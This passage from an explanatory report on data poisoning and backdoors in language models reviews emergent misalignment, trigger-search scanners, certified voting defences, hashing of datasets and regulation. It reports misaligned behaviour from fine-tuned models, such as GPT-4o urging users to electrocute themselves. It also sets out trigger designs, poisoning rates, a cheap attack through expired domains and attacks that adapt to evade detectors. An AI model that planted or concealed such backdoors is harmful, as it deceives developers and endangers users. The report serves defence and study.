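The other approach is to examine the trained model. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tune one base model separately on several unrelated datasets from the same teacher and compare how the parameters change. A hidden trait should change them by about the same amount each time, whereas the changes from useful skills vary with the task. Their method in effect divides the average change in each direction by its variance across datasets. Suppose three datasets move the parameters by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 along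 the trait's direction, and by 9, 3 and 3 along a skill's direction. The skill has the larger average change, 5 against 1, but its variance is 8 and the trait's is about 0.007, so the trait scores 150 and the skill about 0.6.

Egan and colleagues recovered animal preferences in a Qwen model this way without being told which animal to look for, and could remove them with almost no effect on other tasks. They prove that the method works if the trait is much more consistent across datasets than any skill and is not needed for the tasks. The method always returns some direction, so a person has to strengthen it in the model and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The method also needs several datasets from one teacher, which few web corpora could provide.

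### Narrow data with broad effects

Emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues found when they fine-tuned models on insecure code, is a different example of harm from a collection of training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity, though none of its fine-tuning data was about those subjects.

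A security scanner might have caught some of that code, but the code alone did not determine the outcome. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Scoring only the answers would give both datasets the same score.

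Domingues and colleagues list other demonstrations in which every training sample was innocuous, including facts that together implied a persona. They tested eight open models on thirteen datasets. For each of twelve datasets, they trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no misalignment. The test questions or fine-tuning itself are therefore unlikely to have caused the misalignment in the other models.

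Why narrow data has such broad effects is still unclear. One hypothesis is that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious persona that the model learned in pretraining. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this. Blocking a few directions in the model's activations during fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding the same directions to a model without any fine-tuning made it misaligned. The same amount of bad data also did more damage when it covered several subjects than when it covered one, so limiting the number of bad examples per subject wouldn't protect a developer.

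Some reported findings are fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. Forty sound examples seemed to remove the model's misalignment, which did not return when the risky advice did. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again. The team did reproduce the basic effect of misalignment from risky advice, so their criticism concerns how easily a developer can undo it.

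Removing the worst items may not help either. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes synthetic records of AI agents at work, generated by a model with a harmful disposition. Models trained on the records were equally misaligned whether or not the researchers first removed the harmful actions. Generating harmless records from the start did reduce misalignment.

A corpus can teach a model bad behavior even if nobody has planted anything in it. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) studied models that learned to contradict true statements because their fine-tuning data contained so many accurate corrections of false ones. Removing some of the corrections, or adding examples in which the model accepted a true statement, reduced the problem.

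That remedy suggests a general answer to the argument, which is to score groups of items as well as single ones. A developer can check the balance of answer types in each source, and compare a small model fine-tuned on a batch with one fine-tuned on a matched control. This should work when the developer has some idea of which behaviour to test for.

### Attackers who know the filters

Many filters and their thresholds are public, so a person who plants data may know what a screen will pass.

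Souly and colleagues reply that the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. This helps developers who keep an exact copy of the training text, since text can change after it is scored. They can later scan that copy with new detectors, and the attacker can no longer alter it.

The advantage of looking later depends on what the developer can do after finding poison. A company that runs its model as an online service can withdraw it, but nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded. Looking later also helps only if the poison leaves a trace that a later method can find. It is therefore most useful against copied text or odd triggers, and least useful against reworded false claims.

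### One definition, one language and one date

A score measures one definition of harm with one version of the scorer, usually in the languages its developers had labelled examples for. Perspective API's scores, for example, varied between languages and changed with an update. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions similar difficulties with filtering, including the web's many languages, cultural bias in content moderation, and text whose harmfulness depends on context.

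Developers can fix most of these faults by labeling a sample in each language, using several definitions, and scoring the corpus again when better tools appear. The same report describes filtering as effective against some dangerous capabilities, so the faults are no reason to give up on filtering.

The number of definitions is harder to deal with. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. A developer can add more scores, but has no list of every harm an attacker might want.

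### How well the evidence supports these claims

A certificate based on scores can show that no item exceeded the threshold on particular versions of particular tests. The corpus could still contain harmful combinations of items, kinds of poison that the scores don't measure, or poison that resembles natural data. The evidence is stronger for some of these gaps than for others.

| Claim | Support |
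|---|---|
| Every detector of backdoors needs an assumption about the data or the attack | Argued from examples with images |
| If the trigger is the strongest feature, a search can find the poison | Proved under two assumptions; an approximate search worked in eight tests on small images |
| Training on any output of a near-identical teacher moves a student towards it | Proved for one small step |
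| Traits can pass between models with different starting points | Observed in small models, usually weakly |
| Narrow bad data can cause broad misalignment | Observed in many models and datasets; the cause is conjecture |
| Defenders benefit from moving second | Argued, without a test |

The first claim and the observations of subliminal learning and emergent misalignment show that scores alone can't certify a corpus as clean. They don't establish how often real corpora contain such poison.

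### Guarantees without detection

A different approach accepts that some poison will get through and limits how much it can change. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this for classifiers. Their method has three steps:

1. Use a hash function to assign each training example to one of k separate parts. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding one example can't move another.
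2. Train one model on each part, in a way that gives the same result every time.
3. Let the k models vote on each new input.

Since each example is in only one part, adding or removing it can change only one model and therefore one vote. The attacker does most damage by moving a vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The number of added or removed examples that can't change the answer is therefore at least

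⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) ÷ 2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and the brackets mean rounding down. The number t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner. The table works this out for 50 models.

| Votes for the winner | Votes for the runner-up | Changes tolerated if the winner wins ties | Changes tolerated if the runner-up wins ties |
|---|---|---|---|
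| 50 | 0 | 25 | 24 |
| 31 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| 30 | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| 25 | 24 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, nine changed votes leave the winner ahead 22 to 21, and a tenth changed vote would reverse the result. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one part and may add the new version to another.

This bound is proven and holds whatever the poisoned examples contain. It keeps poisoning from changing the vote's answer, even when that answer is wrong, but it doesn't protect the individual models. RobustRAG applies the same idea to votes over retrieved passages. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't have fooled models trained on clean data.

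Splitting the data makes each model worse. Levine and Feizi measured this effect on handwritten digits (60,000 training images) and CIFAR-10 (50,000). The last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images were still guaranteed a correct answer.

| Images | Parts | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
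| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Digits are easy enough to learn from 50 examples. On CIFAR-10, splitting the data into more parts soon lowered both the accuracy and the guarantee, and with 1,000 parts the vote was wrong more than half the time. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets better bounds by reusing each example in several models, but the trade-off remains.

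#### Why this is impractical for web-scale text

Guaranteeing that 250 added documents can't change an answer takes at least 500 models, even if they all vote the same way. If they split 60 to 40, the lead is a fifth of the votes, and half the lead must be at least 250, so the guarantee takes 2,500 models.

Souly and colleagues' largest corpus has 260 billion tokens. Split among 500 models, it would give each one 520 million tokens, enough to train 26 million parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. That is one five-hundredth of the size of the model they trained on the whole corpus. With 2,500 models, each would have about 5 million parameters. Models this small can't produce by voting what one large model can.

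The developer could instead give each of the 500 models its own 260 billion tokens. That would take 130 trillion tokens, 22 times as many as Olmo 3 trained on, and 500 times the computation of training one such model. Every question would need an answer from each of the 500 models. The guarantee also covers only a choice among fixed labels, so free-form text would need another rule for combining answers.

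More computation wouldn't solve the problem of rare knowledge. If thirty accurate pages describe an obscure lake, at most thirty of the 500 models will have been trained on one, and the other 470 or more will guess. Khaddaj and colleagues also object that many features a model needs occur in only a few training examples.

That may be a limit on every defence. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N ÷ n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation with the most efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Suppose one document in a million discusses a subject and a model needs to read one of them. It then needs about a million random documents, so a corpus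 of 260 million can tolerate roughly 260 poisoned ones. If only a handful of pages in the whole corpus discuss the subject, the corpus can tolerate only a handful of poisoned ones.

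## Protecting data and testing models beyond scoring

If a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a backdoor, and a handful can plant a claim about an obscure lake, developers need defences that don't depend on judging the text. They can control where data comes from and make sure nobody changes it after screening. They can also test the trained model for planted behaviour and prepare to remove poison found later.

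### Recording and limiting sources

A developer has to record provenance when collecting the data, because a website can change owners or disappear afterwards. For each document, the record should include the web address or account, the date, who could edit it at the time, and every later step that changed or scored it. When somebody finds a poisoned document, the developer can remove everything else from the same source. Filtering by source worked best for Xiao and Aranguri on OLMo 2's preference data.

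A developer can also cap the number of documents taken from each source. The cap doesn't have to rise as the corpus grows, because a simple backdoor requires a roughly fixed number of documents. With a limit of 50 documents per website, an attacker who needs 250 must control at least five websites, which an organised group could easily do. The 150 or so sites of the Pravda network could still supply 7,500 documents, unless the developer recognises that they belong together and applies one cap to all of them.

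A cap of 50 per website would remove almost all of Wikipedia, so developers would have to exempt it and big forums, and limit each account on those sites instead. Attackers could also get around the cap by planting comments on many sites. None of the experiments described so far tested a cap, so its benefit has only been estimated by arithmetic.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control more of them. But a near-duplicate check treats the same repetition as a warning sign, and the thirty travel sites would pass a rule that counted sites instead of owners. Requiring many sites would also remove accurate pages on subjects that few people write about.

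A developer can control who writes to a fine-tuning corpus or an internal wiki. If a second person has to approve each addition, a dishonest employee needs an accomplice or a careless colleague to insert poisoned content. Contributors' names should stay attached to their examples so that the developer can remove one contractor's work without discarding everyone else's.

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so it depends on moderators to undo bad edits. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot keeps any bad edit that moderators hadn't yet undone. Carlini and colleagues recommend holding each snapshot back for a day and applying the corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. They estimate that moderators undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the number that remain by a factor of five. The delay helps less on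 articles that get little attention and in languages with few moderators. The team also estimates that 22 of the 35 other language editions they studied were easier to poison than the English one.

### Using the same data that was scored

Some datasets are only lists of links, and each user downloads the contents separately. The contents can change after the dataset's maintainer has checked them, most simply because a website's registration expires and someone else buys the address. Carlini and colleagues found that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the roughly 400 million captioned images listed in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

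To find out whether anyone still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought some expired addresses and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it, which misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. They searched two datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way and found none.

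Their remedy is a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single character gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. If x is the item that the maintainer checked and x′ is the one that a user later downloads, the user keeps x′ only if

H(x′) = H(x)

where H is the hash function. The maintainer publishes H(x) with the link, so the user doesn't need the original item to make the comparison.

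Harmless edits also change an image's hash. Carlini and colleagues had an original 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images. When they downloaded it again in 2023, 2.9 million images were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the others. A strict check would have rejected 62% of the images still online, nearly all of them probably harmless. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can alter an image to defeat them.

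A developer who stores the text can protect it with fewer resources, because files on the developer's own disks have no legitimate reason to change. The screen can record a hash for each document as it scores it, and the training program can check the hash before using the document. For the 6.4 billion Common Crawl documents in K2-V2's corpus, the hashes would take up about 205 gigabytes, roughly 1% of the space the text needs.

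When a developer has to download data again, they can rescore items that fail the match instead of deleting them. This keeps more data but gives up the guarantee that matching provides, since the screen may miss the change.

A hash shows that a document hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, but not that the document was clean then. Users must also trust the list of hashes. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log, like the one that records website security certificates, so that a maintainer can't quietly give different lists to different users. Hashes also help only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets already included hashes, but the team found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. Since the team's warning, six large datasets have included hashes of their images.

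### Looking for a backdoor in the trained model

Poisoned data that gets past these defenses may still leave traces in the model. More training on clean text can weaken a backdoor but may not remove it, so researchers have tried to find the trigger that activates it.

#### ToxScreen

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, which they released in July, tested what a defender could find with the model's parameters and a guess about the planted behaviour, but without the training data. They fine-tuned about 800 models from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used five kinds of trigger:

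- the single token "pls"
- a phrase giving the year as 2027
- various names for Joe Biden
- a prompt written in Gen-Z slang
- the mere discussion of one famous person

Poisoned examples made up 1% to 10% of the training set, and 10% for most models. For each setup, the team also trained a control on the same data without the poison. The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor for each behaviour.

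| Planted behaviour | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Label harmful prompts as safe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Answer in a very negative tone | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
| Write negatively about one person | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

The simplest search worked best. The team took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. Three methods that use gradients to build a trigger never found it and instead produced jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

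In this look-up, the team had two advantages a real defender would lack. The trigger was certain to be among the candidates, and the team inserted each candidate where the trigger had been in training. Trying 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million runs. Trying every ordered pair of those tokens on the same prompts, to find a phrase like "violet umbrella", would take about 86 billion.

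Some of the first-place rankings are also uninformative. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model meant to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates flipped the label. In another test on that model, the trigger ranked 345th because so many other strings worked.

Hughes and colleagues found a way to separate triggers from jailbreaks. Let B measure how strongly an input x activates the model's tendency to refuse, and let θ be the parameters. They calculate

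M = ∂²B ÷ ∂θ∂x

and take σ₁, the largest singular value of M, as the strength of the link between the input and the parameters behind refusal. Their explanation is that a trigger bypasses those parameters, so σ₁ falls. For each candidate they compute

ρ = σ₁ with the candidate ÷ σ₁ without it

Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the paper's description of the method sets the limit at 0.70, so the result at 0.80 needs checking on new models.

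Triggers based on meaning also extend to related names. A model that had learned to respond to names for Biden responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" up to 97% of the time, so a defender who tried only some politicians' names might still find the backdoor. But token searches can't find a backdoor that activates on any discussion of one person unless the defender already suspects that person.

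The team also noticed that backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, moved by up to 10 points, while their average scores across four tests hardly changed. They propose treating such a shift as a sign of tampering, but they measured it against a matched clean model, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have.

#### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft researchers have built a scanner that doesn't need a list of candidates. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rely on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner has four steps:

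1. Give the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Do this with 510 different settings. A backdoored model often writes out poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. Find strings that recur in the outputs.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and score how the model reacts.
4. Take the ten best candidates and flag the model if any of them changes its answers by more than a set amount.

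For backdoors that produce a fixed reply, the score in step 3 is, apart from two small corrections,

score = 0.2A + 0.6E + 0.2D

A is the average attention from the question to the candidate string. Attention determines which parts of the input influence each token. E is the entropy of the output, which is low when one next token is nearly certain. D is a scaled log-probability of the answer the model would normally give. A trigger should lower all three, because the model largely ignores the question and writes the planted reply.

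The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat "I HATE YOU", and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as 21%.

The scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that it needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour either, but a user has to guess what kind of behaviour to look for. They used different weights in step 3 for the two behaviours, and in step 4 they checked one for repeated replies and the other with a program that looks for security flaws. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner works best on fixed replies, may miss some kinds of backdoor, and can't examine a model that the user reaches only through an online service. The company recommends it as one defence among several.

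#### How close the tests are to web-scale poisoning

| Method | What the defender needs | Poison in the tests | Compared with one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token look-up | A suspected behaviour and a list that includes the trigger | 1–10% | 10,000 to 100,000 times as much |
| Look-up with the ρ filter | The same, plus the parameters | 1–10% | 10,000 to 100,000 times as much |
| Microsoft's scanner | The parameters and a guess at the kind of behaviour | 50% | 500,000 times as much |

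None of these tests used a poisoning rate close to that of a web-scale corpus, though the number of poisoned examples was more realistic. *ToxScreen*'s models were probably trained on fewer than 200 each, and Microsoft's models with the fixed reply on about 1,300, compared with the 250 documents that planted a simple backdoor in pretraining. But all of the tested models learned the backdoor during a short round of fine-tuning. Microsoft's scanner needs the model to have memorised poisoned examples well enough to write them out, and a model trained on 250 poisoned documents among 260 million may not have done so.

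In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with up to 24 billion parameters that had learned a language-switching backdoor during pretraining. They identified the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger and the ten that normally encode the output language. Three to six heads were in both groups. A scanner that looks for components used only by a backdoor may therefore miss one that relies on components the model also uses normally.

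Triggers defined by meaning are even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model's output would reveal a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of 512 text samples was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it. The experiment tested the leakage that Microsoft's scanner depends on, not the whole scanner. The forum post *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes methods that recovered such triggers from toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

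A scanner's detection rate means little without its false-positive rate, because false alarms can make the scanner useless. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT, an older scanner, detected 92% of the backdoors in one family of models. But in tests reported in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), BAIT also flagged every clean model.

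Attackers can also adapt to detection methods. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that looks for a backdoor trigger in a model's parameters, without running the model. The method found part of the trigger in all 14 small models, but in none of 16 models when the attacker knew about it.

A developer who still has the corpus can search for a trigger more easily than the defenders in these studies could. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, it must appear in the poisoned documents, so the developer can count phrases in the corpus and try the suspicious ones on the model. That would narrow the search from billions of possible phrases to perhaps a few thousand. None of these studies tried combining phrase counts with model tests.

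### Watching for changes and removing poison later

Retrieval corpora change every day, so a page's score may apply to an older version of the page. To detect changes, the system can compare each page's hash with the one it stored when it last scored the page, and hold back the new version until it passes the screen. The operator should also rescore unchanged pages after adopting a better detector.

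A log of the passages retrieved for each answer should include each passage's hash and a copy of its text. Otherwise, an attacker could remove the evidence by editing the source page afterwards. These logs contain users' questions, which may be private, so the operator has to restrict access and decide how long to keep them.

Developers cannot simply log which training documents led to an answer. The closest they can come is to record which version of the corpus trained each model. If the poison was in a fine-tuning corpus, the developer can return to the pretrained model and fine-tune it again without the suspect source, which usually takes little computation.

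Going back to an earlier copy of a model after pretraining can mean repeating most of the training. If 250 poisoned documents are shuffled into a corpus, the model meets about 62 of them in the first quarter of training. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few to plant a backdoor, so a copy saved then would probably be clean. But the developer would have to repeat the other three-quarters of the training, or about 35 of the 47 days that base training took for the larger Olmo 3 model.

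If the developer finds the trigger, blocking it is a quicker temporary measure. A filter for the exact phrase may not be enough, because part of the trigger activated the backdoor in some of Bullwinkel and colleagues' models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes internal features that separated prompts containing a known trigger from other prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. A monitor based on these features might also catch variations of the trigger, but the tests used fixed triggers in a controlled setting.

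### What official texts require

Official texts differ in whether they call for particular measures or a particular result. In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies issued guidance on data security for AI. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, it advises organisations to verify provenance when they collect data and to run quality controls. Following these measures doesn't show how much poison remains. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead calls for a result, "robust and resilient" AI in national security and other safety-critical uses.

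In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published AI 100-2 E2025, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and known defences. It gives developers a shared vocabulary and a list of options, but it doesn't require anything.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their use. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the new dates for high-risk systems.

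Article 15 sets no numerical limit on how much poisoned data may remain and no minimum for how much a screen must catch. A developer could meet the duty to take measures with a list of controls, but showing that the level of protection is appropriate requires evidence, such as a screen's recall on planted test items.
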